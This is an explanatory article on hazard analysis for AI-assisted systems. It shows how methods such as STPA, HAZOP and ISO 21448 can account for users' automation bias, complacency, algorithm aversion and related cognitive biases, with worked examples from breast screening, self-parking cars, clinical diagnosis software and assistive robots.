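# Hazard analysis that accounts for the cognitive biases of people who use AI systems

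## Hazard analysis and users' cognitive biases: the basic terms

A hazard analysis is a structured study of how a system could cause harm, which engineers carry out before the harm happens. Aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry have relied on such studies for decades, and analysts now also apply them to AI systems. Many AI systems produce output that a person reads, checks or acts on, and that person's judgement errs in partly predictable ways. Psychologists define a cognitive bias as a systematic, repeatable departure of human judgement from a stated standard. An analysis that leaves out these biases is valid only if users always act as the designer hoped.

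The various methods of hazard analysis share a purpose, which Leveson (2013), in *What is STPA?*, describes as finding the scenarios that lead to hazards, and so to losses, in order to eliminate or control them. Her own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats accidents as failures of control and not only of components. A hazard analysis produces a list of hazards, an account of how each could arise, and requirements for the design or for the way people work with it. Makers of medical devices usually add an estimate of risk. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk in its standard *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019) as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

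Analysts do best to begin early in the design. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, point out that flaws discovered late mean costly rework, and they refine the analysis as the design gains detail. ISO's process continues after launch, through the whole life of the product, and includes collecting information from its use. This is particularly important with AI because users' behavior can change. Health Education England, in *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, warns that clinicians can grow steadily less critical of a tool once they use it routinely and successfully, so an analysis done at launch may no longer describe how they use it a year later.

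### From hazard to harm

An imaginary software tool for breast screening serves as an example. It marks suspicious areas on mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. A radiologist looks at the image and the marks and decides which women to recall for further tests. The tool can miss a cancer or mark healthy tissue.

Suppose a woman has a small tumour that is visible on her image, but the tool leaves it unmarked. The radiologist, who has seen the tool find many cancers, looks over the unmarked image quickly and gives the all-clear. The tumour grows until the woman's next appointment, and by then treatment is harder and less likely to work. Her worsened illness is the harm, or the "loss" in STPA terms.

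ISO defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", which does not settle which link in this chain is the hazard. The consultancy Johner Institute gives the example of a software bug that leads to a wrong display, then to the wrong medication and an injured patient. The bug, the display and the medication all fit the definition, and the institute reports that companies regularly argue about which one is the hazard. One solution it offers is to reserve the word for the last link before people are exposed to danger. Leveson and Thomas are stricter. They define a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings and that designers can do something to prevent. Both rules place the hazard near the end of the chain. For the screening tool, the hazard is that a woman with a visible cancer leaves with an all-clear. If her tumour grows slowly, the next screening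 may catch it before it causes harm, but the all-clear is still a hazard because nobody can count on the tumour growing slowly.

A risk control is a measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm. The hospital could change the design so that the marks appear only after the radiologist has recorded her own opinion. It could add a barrier, such as a second radiologist who reads the same image alone, with a set procedure for settling disagreements. Or it could train staff on the kinds of tumour the tool tends to miss. Controls can also create new risks, which ISO covers in a separate clause. For example, Health Education England recommends delaying AI advice to prevent uncritical acceptance, but notes that people who see the advice late are more likely to reject it wrongly.

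### Users who do nothing unusual

The intended user is the person or group for whom the developer designs the system, as stated in its intended use. Here, the intended users are radiologists trained in screening. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration asks makers to study these users' characteristics and lists fourteen, from physical strength to willingness to learn a new device. The list includes memory and other cognitive abilities but has no separate entry for systematic errors of judgement.

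Under FDA's 2016 definition, a use error occurs when a user acts, or fails to act, in a way the manufacturer did not expect, the result differs from what the user expected, device failure is not the sole cause, and harm did or could follow. The radiologist's all-clear meets these conditions if the manufacturer expected her to read every image herself. If the manufacturer expected her to rely on the marks, then on a strict reading there was no use error. A broader definition is more useful for AI, in which a use error is any act or omission by a user that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. Her all-clear is a use error under this definition in both cases. FDA revised its guidance in August 2026, and according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the main purpose was to align its terms with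 international standards, and its core expectations stayed the same.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the developer did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. For instance, a short-staffed clinic might let its radiologists open only the images that carry a mark. The Johner Institute remarks that the term misleads many readers, because "misuse" in the standards does not imply bad intentions. Recklessness and sabotage are called abnormal use. According to the consultancy Research Collective, FDA's revised wording defines abnormal use as a conscious, deliberate violation that the maker could not reasonably control through interface design. A radiologist who trusts a tool too much has committed no such violation. Her use is normal under IEC's *Medical devices* (2015), the usability standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission, which counts both correct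 use and use errors as normal use.

The radiologist's role in the missed cancer is hard to identify with older methods, which involve dividing a system into components and examining how each could fail. An analyst who checks each component will find nothing broken. The software ran as specified, since no such tool finds every cancer. The screen showed the right image, and the radiologist was qualified, awake and acting in good faith.

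Accidents of this kind predate AI. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev aircraft that landed in Moscow in 2012. Because the landing was soft and there was a crosswind, the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate. Without that signal, the thrust reversers, which slow a plane on the runway, would not deploy. The pilots believed the reversers would deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The plane accelerated and hit a highway embankment. Every part worked as designed, and the pilots acted sensibly given their false belief about the state of the aircraft.

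### The monitor's predicament and the biases that go with it

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is an early statement of the problem, written about process plants and flight decks. Engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. If the computer weighs more variables than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot follow its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Even a highly motivated person can keep watching a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour, and operators do not closely watch an automatic system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

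The radiologist has one advantage over Bainbridge's operator, which is that she can see the whole image and read it herself. But her hospital presumably bought the tool because it finds cancers that radiologists overlook, so the same irony arises whenever she and the tool disagree. Bainbridge blamed designers rather than operators, because designers automate what they can and leave people "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The terms for cognitive biases describe what people then do in that position.

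Automation bias means giving an automated recommendation more weight than its reliability warrants. A person makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong recommendation, like a driver who follows the satnav into a road clearly signed as closed. A person makes an error of omission by missing something the automation failed to flag, like a writer who sends a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the spellchecker didn't underline it. The radiologist makes the first error if she recalls a healthy woman because of a false mark, and the second if she misses an unmarked tumour. Health Education England's interviewees worried about errors of omission even in low-risk uses, where staff under pressure may come to treat a missing flag as a sign that nothing is wrong.

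Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its actual reliability calls for, as when a driver with lane-keeping assistance starts to read messages after a few uneventful months. Researchers disagree about how far this differs from automation bias, since inattention and excessive trust can lead a person to miss the same failure. Both definitions also require someone to know how reliable the tool is before calling anyone's trust excessive, and little may be known about the reliability of a new AI system.

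The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, rejecting or discounting algorithmic advice that is better than one's own judgement. For example, a commuter whose navigation app once sent her into a traffic jam ignores it for the rest of the year and gets home later on most days. In a related problem, alert fatigue, people stop responding to alerts after too many false ones. This can be rational, because a person who discounts a tool that is usually wrong may be judging it well.

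Three more biases occur in everyday life and also affect how people use AI. Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept what agrees with an opinion one already holds and to overlook what does not. Someone who believes that the full moon keeps him awake remembers the nights that fit. Similarly, a radiologist who thinks a shadow is harmless may stop looking when the AI tool leaves it unmarked, even though both are wrong. Anchoring is the pull of an early figure on later estimates. The asking price of a used car influences what the buyer offers, and a suspicion score printed beside an image could influence a radiologist in the same way. Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities to things. Scolding a printer is harmless, but a user may also take a chatbot's fluent apology as evidence that it has understood its mistake.

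These cognitive biases differ from statistical bias, though both are often just called "bias." Statistical bias is a skew in data or in a model's output, and engineers can measure it without studying users. Suppose the screening tool learned from too few images of dense breast tissue and misses more cancers there. That is a fault in the tool, and developers would look for the remedy in the training data. If radiologists also trust the tool equally on every image, they trust it too much for the women it serves worst, and the harm is concentrated in that group. An analyst has to record both problems because correcting one, whether with better data or a new reading procedure, will not correct the other.

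### Why a bias is usually a cause and not a hazard

Leveson and Thomas list "operator is distracted" among the causes of hazards that beginners mistake for hazards themselves. "Radiologist shows automation bias" belongs on the same list. The bias can cause harm only when the tool makes the kind of error the radiologist tends to defer to, in a setting where nobody else catches the result.

In an invented example, an AI tool misses the cancer in 100 of 1,000 women whose images show one. A radiologist reading those 100 images without the tool would overlook 20 of the cancers, while one who relies on the absence of marks would overlook 40. If a second reader catches half of the cancers the first overlooks, 10 women are wrongly told they are clear when the radiologist works without the tool, and 20 when the radiologist relies on it. The bias causes the extra 10 errors, but only in combination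 with misses by the tool and the second reader. On the other 900 images, the same reliance does no harm and probably helps some women whose cancers the radiologist would have overlooked alone. Engineers call failures dependent when one makes another more likely, and here the tool's miss doubles the radiologist's chance of overlooking the cancer. Algorithm aversion, by contrast, does harm only when the tool is right and the radiologist is wrong.

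The distinction affects which controls an analyst considers. If the analyst lists "automation bias" as the hazard, they have named a tendency in the radiologist's thinking, and the obvious control is to tell her to be more careful. Listing "a woman with a visible cancer leaves with an all-clear" gives the analyst reason to examine everything that could produce that state, including the tool's misses, the screen layout and the number of images per hour, all of which can be changed.

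Specialists disagree about how an analyst should find and treat these causes, and five views recur.

- Proponents of STPA model the user as a controller who acts on beliefs about the system, and look for the ways in which those beliefs could become false.
- Others go through the design part by part with guide words such as LATE or MORE, or with lists of known failure modes, to make themselves imagine what a user might do wrong.
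- Practitioners of human reliability analysis try to give the biased judgement a number, the human error probability, and to weigh it along with the other barriers against an accident.
- Usability engineers put real users in front of the product, on the ground, which FDA shares, that many use errors only come to light when someone watches simulated use.
- The remaining view rejects the search for bias as such, and *The ironies of human factors* (2025) supports it with the argument that the variability of human performance is an indispensable asset, which engineers wrongly treat as a liability.

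The disputes between them turn on four questions.

- How well can anyone predict which biases will appear, in which users and how strongly?
- Do the methods find the hazards that follow from biases, or mainly those that the analysts already had in mind?
- Can a human reviewer count as a safeguard, even where the law requires one, if the reviewer's errors depend on the AI's?
- And what should an analyst do about chatbots and agents, whose users and uses nobody can list in advance?

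## Modelling the user as a controller with mistaken beliefs (STPA)

People rarely choose an action they know is unsafe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (Harrington, 2025) points out that after an accident, there is usually a rational explanation for why the action seemed reasonable at the time. When analysts using STPA identify a user action that could cause harm, they therefore ask what the user would have to believe for the action to look right, and what in the design or working conditions would lead to that belief.

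Leveson and Thomas give an example from a flight simulator at the University of Graz. Pilots kept breaking its pedals, although the same pedals hold up in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software did not reproduce this movement. Without that cue, the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The best remedy was to correct the software, but someone who looked only at the pilots and the pedals might have retrained the pilots or bought stronger pedals.

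The conditions of work can mislead people in the same way. Harrington describes a nurse in a Tennessee hospital who in 2017 gave a patient vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, instead of the sedative Versed. The patient died. The unit was badly short-staffed, and the nurse, who moved between departments, knew the work in radiology less well than a specialist would. The drug cabinet had undergone a hazard analysis and the nurse had years of training, but nobody had taken the same care to study the conditions in which the nurse would use the cabinet.

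### The four steps

An STPA analyst first agrees with stakeholders on the losses to prevent, then names the hazards that could lead to them. In the breast-screening example, one loss is that a woman's cancer grows untreated, and the hazard is that a woman with a visible cancer leaves with an all-clear. Another loss is needless distress and testing, and the hazard is that a healthy woman receives a recall letter. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards. The analyst then rewrites each hazard as a constraint, for example that a woman with a visible cancer must not leave with an all-clear. A further constraint requires the screening service to discover the error in time if she does. Neither constraint names a solution, because choosing one early could keep the team from seeing a better one.

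In the second step, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. Commands run downwards, from the managers of the screening service to the radiologist and from her to the woman's further care. Feedback runs upwards. Every controller, human or machine, has some way of deciding what to do and a process model (in a person, a mental model). The analyst lists each controller's responsibilities, works out what the controller must know to meet them, and checks that some feedback provides that information. For instance, an aircraft's crew has to switch off the brake computer if it malfunctions. To do that, they must be able to tell that it is malfunctioning, so the cockpit needs a fault display.

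The same reasoning exposes a weakness in the screening example. To judge how much it means when the tool leaves an image unmarked, the radiologist needs to know which cancers the tool misses. She can learn this from her own work only if someone tells her which of the women she cleared later turned out to have cancer. If nobody does, the diagram is missing a feedback arrow. Managers may also have told radiologists to read every image in full, which the diagram would show as an arrow. But Leveson and Thomas stress that an arrow shows only that a command can be sent, and the analyst still has to ask why people might not follow it.

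In the third step, the analyst checks each command for unsafe control actions. The table illustrates the four types with Leveson and Thomas's aircraft brake example and with the radiologist.

| Type of unsafe control action | Aircraft brakes | Breast screening |
|---|---|---|
| Someone withholds the action | The crew leave the brake computer on although the brakes behave abnormally | The radiologist withholds the all-clear from a healthy woman |
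| Someone takes the action | The crew switch the computer off when it works normally and they need its anti-skid function | The radiologist gives the all-clear while the image shows a visible cancer |
| The timing or order is wrong | The crew switch the computer off before automatic braking has finished | The radiologist gives the all-clear before the woman's earlier images arrive for comparison |
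| The duration is wrong | The computer stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | The radiologist stops reading after she has looked at the marked areas |

Leveson and Thomas call these four types "provably complete", meaning that they cover every form an unsafe command can take, though not every reason for it. They also insist that the analyst describe the real situation at this stage, not what the person believes. The analyst should write "while the image shows a visible cancer" rather than "because she thinks the image is clean", since the belief is only one of several possible causes. The analyst also may not remove an entry because a safeguard exists. A second radiologist might catch the missed cancer, but STPA assumes the worst case, in which the second radiologist misses it too.

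The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could happen. The analyst works backwards from the action to the beliefs, feedback and pressures that would produce it, and considers users' biases mainly at this step. Other scenarios begin with a correct command that has no effect, for example when the radiologist orders a recall and the letter goes to an old address.

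### What the operator believed, and how the belief arose

Basic STPA gives engineers little help in explaining why people come to hold false beliefs. In *Engineering for humans*, a 2017 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), France set out to provide that help through an extension that engineers in industry could use and discuss with human factors experts, who specialise in how people work with equipment. The extension separates how operators select control actions, what mental model they hold, and how they update it. The mental model consists of beliefs about the state of the process, how the process behaves, and the environment.

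Her case study was a car that parks itself. *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia et al., 2016), a presentation by a General Motors and MIT team that included France, works through one unsafe control action, in which the driver does not brake when the computer fails to react to an obstacle while parking the car.

The analyst first looks for false beliefs that would explain why the driver does not brake. She may think the parking system is on when it has switched itself off, which is a mistake about the state of the process. She may know that it is on but wrongly expect it to brake by itself, which is a mistake about its behaviour. Or she may be wrong about the environment, because she has not seen an obstacle or does not realise that the car is heading for it.

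The next task is to explain how the belief arose. If the system switched itself off, the driver may have missed the change, in which case a louder chime would help, or may have heard the chime without understanding what it meant, in which case the driver needs a clearer message.

Finally, the analyst assumes that all the driver's beliefs are correct and asks why she might still not brake. She may not know that the brake pedal works while the system is on. She may decide to switch the system off instead, or she may still be waiting for the computer to act.

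This separation is useful because "the driver relies too much on the automation" can describe several of these situations. Better information could correct a driver's false belief that the computer will brake for every obstacle. But a driver who sees that the computer has not reacted and gives it one more second is not misinformed, so the designer would have to change what happens during that second, perhaps by having the car stop whenever the computer is unsure. Green and colleagues also note that people can be aware that they don't know something. A driver who is unsure whether a pedestrian is behind the car may stop to check, so a display that shows uncertainty can be safer than one that always gives a definite answer.

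The team then compared four designs, with levels of automation that follow the scale of the engineering body SAE.

| Design | What the computer does | Driver's unsafe control actions | Computer's unsafe control actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Steers | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| Level 2a | Steers and brakes | 41 | 13 | 54 |
| Level 2b | Steers, brakes, shifts gear and accelerates | 38 | 28 | 66 |
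| Level 3 | Does all this and also detects and responds to objects and events | 44 | 28 | 72 |

As the computer takes over more of the work, the driver's list of unsafe control actions shrinks from 42 to 38, then grows to 44 in the most automated design. The two most automated designs share 32 of these actions, so moving from one to the other removes six and adds twelve. This fits Bainbridge's point that automation changes the operator's tasks rather than simply removing them. The totals don't measure how dangerous each design is, because an action counts once whether drivers would take it every day or never, and another analyst might split one entry into three.

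Other researchers have extended the human side of STPA. STPA-cog combines the method with a model of operator cognition, and a group at the University of Warwick has used the human mental model in STPA to derive test scenarios for driver–vehicle interaction. In a test based on the parking example, the system might switch itself off without a chime before an obstacle appears, and the testers would record whether the driver brakes.

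### One missed cancer, two opposite beliefs

The same procedure works for the radiologist who gives the all-clear when a cancer is visible in the image. The relevant beliefs are about whether the image shows a cancer, how the tool behaves, and whether anyone else will check. Two invented scenarios lead to this unsafe control action from opposite directions.

In a scenario for automation bias, the tumour lies in dense tissue and the tool leaves it unmarked. The radiologist believes that the tool marks practically every cancer she could see herself. She has formed this belief over months in which she saw the tool find cancers every week and never heard of one that it missed, because the women concerned went home and their cancers came to light later, in other clinics. She also assumes that the second radiologist will read the image carefully. She glances at it and clears the woman. Nothing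 in her daily work could have corrected her belief, so a reminder to be careful would change little. The analyst can instead write two constraints on the design:

- The screen must not show the tool's result until the radiologist has recorded her own reading.
- The screening service must tell each radiologist about cancers that later appear in women she cleared, and whether the tool had marked them.

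In a scenario for algorithm aversion, the tool marks the tumour and the radiologist dismisses the mark. Of every 100 marks the tool makes, 95 are false. The software also calculates a score for each mark, and among the ten with the highest scores, four point to a real cancer, including faint ones that radiologists tend to overlook. But the screen draws all marks alike. The radiologist believes that the marks are nearly always wrong. This is true of the marks taken together and badly wrong for the one in front of her, where the tool's judgement is better than her own. Again the design produced the belief, and again the analyst can write constraints:

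- The screen must distinguish marks with high scores from the rest.
- If a radiologist dismisses a mark with a high score, a second radiologist must examine that area before the all-clear goes out.

The analyst also has to treat the two scenarios together, because withholding the tool's result could make the second one more common. Health Education England noted that people are more likely to wrongly reject advice when it comes late. The rule about dismissed marks catches some of those errors, but it doesn't help with the tumour in dense tissue, which has no mark to dismiss. After adding any of these controls, the analyst would go back to the earlier steps, since a new screen or a new duty for the second radiologist adds control actions that could also go wrong.

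### Biases listed as hazards

Each of the constraints above is something an engineer can build and an inspector can check. A recent application of STPA to medical AI shows how an analysis can lose this property. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, studied software that analyses medical data and proposes a diagnosis, together with a module that explains the proposal to the clinician. They listed five hazards:

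- The clinician relies too heavily on the system (automation bias).
- The clinician shows algorithm aversion.
- The system gives inconsistent or unclear explanations.
- Communication between clinician and system breaks down.
- The clinician's understanding does not match the system's output.

They then followed the usual steps and identified 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios. One unsafe control action is failing to review the diagnosis adequately, and another is disregarding the system's recommendations entirely. In one loss scenario, the clinician misreads a technically correct explanation because it does not fit their mental model. The scenarios fell into four areas: limits of the algorithm, limits of computing resources, gaps in the screen design, and clinicians' trust. Hagiwara and colleagues concentrated on the screen and on trust.

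The result was six guidelines. Designers should make explanations clear, show the system's status and reliability, and let clinicians ask for further explanation. They should also keep different explanations consistent, avoid overloading the clinician, and promote calibrated trust, which means trust in proportion to the system's reliability. A prototype applies these guidelines through a confidence score, a score for how well the explanations agree, and prompts for the clinician to reflect before accepting a diagnosis.

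By the standards of STPA's proponents, the first two entries are causes, not hazards. Harrington writes that hazards should never include decisions by individual controllers. The mistake carries over into the constraints. Inverting the first hazard gives the constraint "Clinician must not rely too heavily on CADx system", where CADx stands for computer-aided diagnosis. Nobody can implement or test this, because it does not say how much reliance is too much. The constraint against aversion has the same fault. Together, the two constraints only restate the problem the analysis was meant to solve, which is how to get the clinician to trust the system exactly as much as it deserves.

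Suppose instead that the analysis starts from the patient, and that the software examines photographs of moles. The hazard is that a patient with melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, goes home without a referral. The unsafe control action is that the clinician discharges a patient whose mole is a melanoma. In one loss scenario, the software labels the mole harmless and shows a confidence of 97 per cent. The clinician takes this as the chance that the label is right, although the developer never checked the figure on moles of that kind. A design constraint would then be that the screen must not display a confidence figure for any type of mole on which the developer has not compared such figures with biopsy results. Automation bias is still part of the explanation, but the constraint applies to the screen, which the developer controls.

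Hagiwara and colleagues restricted the analysis to the interaction between clinician and software and set aside data quality and failures of the algorithm. Within those limits, a bias can look like a state of the whole system, which is a reason to put it at the top of the analysis, where nobody will forget it. Because of the restriction, their list of unsafe control actions includes incorrect output but not the reasons for it, so an analyst cannot tell which patients automation bias puts most at risk. Although the constraints are vague, some of the guidelines lead to concrete features, such as a button that calls up further explanation.

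It is unknown whether those features change what clinicians do, because the study's test involved no clinicians. Hagiwara and colleagues used 40 images of moles and melanomas to compare methods that explain an image classifier's output. They proposed that disagreement between explanations could warn the clinician to look again. Two of the methods produce maps of the areas that influenced the result, and the average overlap between the maps was only 0.13, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means they coincide. Two others rate how much certain visual concepts contributed, and these agreed better, with an average similarity of 0.70.

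The agreement scores cast doubt on using the maps as a warning. Hagiwara and colleagues count a score of 0.4 or less as low agreement. They report an average of 0.13 with small variance, so at least four in five images must have scored below that limit. A warning that appears on most images soon leads to alert fatigue. Their example, an unusual mole that the software confidently calls melanoma, scored 0.363, nearly three times the average. They acknowledge that several methods can agree on an explanation of a wrong result, that disagreement does not prove a diagnosis wrong, and that clinicians might rely too heavily on the short summaries a language model writes for the prototype. They leave studies with clinicians to future work.

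### A place for false beliefs, but no list of biases

STPA can fairly be criticised for telling analysts to look for a flawed mental model but largely leaving them to think of the flaws. Leveson and Thomas list some in the last appendix of their handbook, including confusion about which mode a system is in, lowered alertness when a display rarely changes, and "complacency and overreliance on automation", but they describe the list as far from exhaustive and advise teams to bring in a human factors expert. Such experts are scarce. Harrington counts only 15 universities in the United States with a registered undergraduate programme in the field, and remarks that engineers often think they can spot these problems without training because they are human themselves.

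The lack of a list is principled. Leveson and Thomas think it is hopeless to check every possible flaw in a complex system for potential harm. They want analysts to start from the hazards and work backwards, which leaves far fewer causes to consider, and they warn against using even their own appendix as a checklist. An analyst who started from a list of biases could easily reverse that order and fill pages with tendencies that have no link to any loss.

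Harrington's thesis offers a way around this. She keeps the backward order and supplies prompts only after the analyst has identified an unsafe control action. Her 113 prompts fall into four classes. In 46 prompts, the person receives correct information but still acts unsafely, and in 33 the information is inadequate. Another 17 cover safe commands that do not arrive as intended, and the last 17 cover safe commands that arrive but do not have the intended effect. Each prompt is a sentence with blanks for the controller, the information and the context.

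Several of these prompts closely match biases seen in users of AI. One describes a person who skips a required check of an input because errors are rare, which is how the radiologist came to clear the tumour in dense tissue. Another describes someone who distrusts a source because it has recently been inaccurate, as in the scenario for aversion. A third describes someone who treats two sources as independent when both rest on the same data, as a radiologist might by counting the tool's mark and its score as two separate opinions. A separate table covers cognitive biases themselves, including the tendency to repeat what people did in the most recent similar incident. It has no prompt for anchoring or anthropomorphism, so an analyst studying a chatbot would have to add them.

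Harrington tried the prompts on one unsafe control action from an earlier STPA of home medical tests in the United States. In it, the Food and Drug Administration acts too late against a manufacturer whose tests give wrong results. The earlier study had found six scenarios for this action, and her prompts led to eleven more. In one of them, users under pressure to get a certain result publicise tricks for obtaining it, and the agency has an outdated understanding of how people use the test. Harrington says this comparison is not a rigorous validation. It covers only one unsafe control action, and any second look at an old analysis would probably turn up something new, even without prompts.

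The prompts also create a lot of work. Applying them to all 12 of Hagiwara and colleagues' unsafe control actions would give an analyst 1,356 sentences to consider, many of them overlapping. Harrington concedes that the volume could be overwhelming and suggests software to select the relevant ones. Even with a good selection, the analyst would have no estimate of how strong each tendency is. In the mammogram example, withholding the tool's result reduces automation bias but may increase aversion, and STPA offers no way to tell which effect is larger.

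## Prompting analysts with guide words and lists of failure modes

Analysts use Harrington's prompts late in an STPA, once they have an unsafe control action to explain. Proponents of guide words and failure-mode lists start with prompts. They think engineers overlook what users do because the design documents don't prompt them to imagine it. A screening tool's specification, for example, describes what the software does with an image but assumes that someone competent reads the result. They propose that a team of people with different backgrounds ask a fixed set of questions about every part of the design, including the parts that a person performs.

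### HAZOP and deviations from the intended design

The best-known method of this kind is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. The chemical company ICI developed it in the early 1970s for its plants, and according to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), it later spread to nuclear power, petroleum, food and water, and the railways. As *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains, the method assumes that a problem can arise only when something deviates from the intended design. The team looks for such deviations in a set order:

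1. It picks an element of the design and a property of that element, such as a valve and its flow.
2. It adds a guide word, such as NO, MORE, LESS, EARLY or OTHER THAN. Each word has a fixed meaning. NO, for example, means that the intended thing does not happen at all.
3. The combination gives a deviation. MORE flow means that too much liquid passes through the valve.
4. The team looks for causes, such as a worker who misreads a gauge.
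5. It works out the consequence, perhaps an overflowing tank.
6. It notes any existing safeguard, such as a level alarm, and decides whether the plant needs another.

The team then moves on to the next word, skipping the many combinations that make no sense. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) says guide words are there "to stimulate imaginative ideas and initiate discussions".

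A pipe has obvious properties, such as flow, pressure and temperature. Someone who wants to study a person's judgement must first decide what its properties are, and the same work on human–robot interaction points out that no systematic method exists for adapting the words to a new field. Some adaptations have become methods in their own right, such as SHARD, which applies guide words to the flow of data in software. For the radiologist in the screening example, suitable properties are the attention she gives to the image, the weight she gives to the tool's marks, and the moment at which she sees the tool's result. An invented HAZOP of her judgement might contain these entries:

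| Guide word | Deviation in the radiologist's judgement | Bias that would produce it | Hazardous result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO (attention) | She does not examine areas without marks | Automation bias (omission) | A woman with a visible cancer leaves with an all-clear |
| LESS (attention) | She checks unmarked areas less carefully as uneventful months go by | Complacency | A woman with a visible cancer leaves with an all-clear |
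| MORE (weight) | She accepts a false mark against the evidence of the image | Automation bias (commission) | A healthy woman receives a recall letter |
| LESS (weight) | She dismisses a correct mark on a faint tumour | Algorithm aversion | A woman with a visible cancer leaves with an all-clear |
| EARLY (timing) | She sees a low suspicion score first and rates the image close to it | Anchoring | A woman with a visible cancer leaves with an all-clear |
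| LATE (timing) | She sees a correct mark after making up her mind and explains it away | Confirmation bias | A woman with a visible cancer leaves with an all-clear |

The first four rows agree with *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, which treats both over-reliance and under-reliance as sources of missed findings and false alarms. The two rows on timing conflict with each other, as the STPA scenarios did. A team that went through the guide words again after changing the screen design would notice the conflict before anyone built the new screen.

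Unlike an STPA analyst, a HAZOP team may count existing safeguards. In the first row, the team would list the second radiologist as a safeguard and might decide that no further action is needed.

### Comparing the system with what its user expects

HAZOP measures deviations from the designer's intention, but users can make mistakes even when the product does exactly what the designer intended. Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, therefore measure deviations from the user's expectations. In their method, EHAZOP (ethical HAZOP), MORE means a function or characteristic is greater than the user expects, and LATE means it comes later than the user expects. A screening tool that misses one cancer in ten, as its specification allows, shows no deviation in an ordinary HAZOP, but in EHAZOP its sensitivity is LESS than a radiologist expects if she believes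 it misses almost none.

Teams apply the guide words to the system's functions, its physical design and its degree of autonomy. They can also combine these aspects, for example by asking what would happen if a function had less autonomy than the user expects.

Menon and Rainer tried this with five participants and Ari, an assistive robot with a touchscreen. The participants were university researchers who had already expressed interest in such workshops (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2025, *X-HAZOP*). The group considered three of the robot's functions: reminding its user to take medicine, offering a video call with a relative when the user seems lonely, and suggesting stretching exercises when the user has not moved for a while.

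The participants identified loss of privacy, lack of informed consent, dehumanisation, robot addiction and erosion of confidence under the guide word MORE. In erosion of confidence, the robot's prompts make the user doubt her own feelings, and she may come to believe that she wants company when she does not. This resembles automation bias, except that the wrong recommendation concerns the user's own state of mind. The participants found loss of trust, deception, lack of respect for cultural diversity and what they called lack of associative control under OPPOSITE, alone or combined with autonomy. In lack of associative control, the robot offers socialising as a cure for something unpleasant, and the user may come to think of it that way. The British standard that lists ethical hazards of robots includes neither this hazard nor erosion of confidence.

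The later paper covers a second workshop, which Menon and Rainer had not yet analysed when they published. It involved thirteen pupils aged 13 to 17 and a smaller robot, Pepper. Of those who answered the question, 75 per cent thought they would have missed at least one hazard without EHAZOP. The combined list from both workshops includes a user who relies on the medicine reminder and begins to trust the robot with wider medical matters. It also includes a user who wrongly believes that the robot is monitoring her. She might wait for help after a fall instead of calling for it.

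These results are weak evidence that the guide words find hazards. Neither workshop had a control group, so nobody knows what similar people would have found in the same time by talking about the robot without guide words. The 75 per cent is the pupils' opinion of what they would have missed. Applying eight guide words to three functions produces 24 questions, before anyone turns to physical design or autonomy, and both groups ran out of time. Menon and colleagues call the work a proof of concept.

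Several entries, such as "robot addiction", name a tendency in the user, as Hagiwara and colleagues' hazards did. The participants' notes are sometimes more useful than the labels. For example, participants attributed the addiction to repeated interruptions by the exercise function, and a designer can limit how often the robot interrupts.

### Where a driver's misuse begins

ISO 21448 gives carmakers guide words that follow the driver's thinking. It is a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which deals with cars that are dangerous although nothing in them has broken. The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. The scope text of the final draft, reproduced by the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, excludes intentional actions that clearly violate the intended use, such as attaching a substitute hand to the wheel to fool the sensor that checks for hands. A driver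 who trusts the car too much is still within scope.

*Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (Patel, Jung and Cakir, 2025) describes how an annex to the standard links stages in a "human misuse process" to guide words. The paper uses two stages: recognition, where the guide word "false recognition" means that the driver's perception differs from reality, and judgement, where "misjudgement" means that the driver chooses the wrong action for the situation. An analyst can extend the sequence to the action stage, where a driver may see and decide correctly but press the wrong pedal.

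In their example, a self-driving car on a two-lane, one-way motorway is moving from the right lane to the left in clear daylight, where the lane markings are missing. The system reaches its limits and prompts the driver to take over, with a sound and a message on the display. False recognition leads the driver to take over late, while misjudgement leads her to take over in time but steer too little. Either way, the car may leave its lane. Patel and colleagues think misuse is especially likely when drivers are convinced that the automation is practically flawless. They built the scenario and the display in a driving simulator but did not evaluate whether the display reduces misuse.

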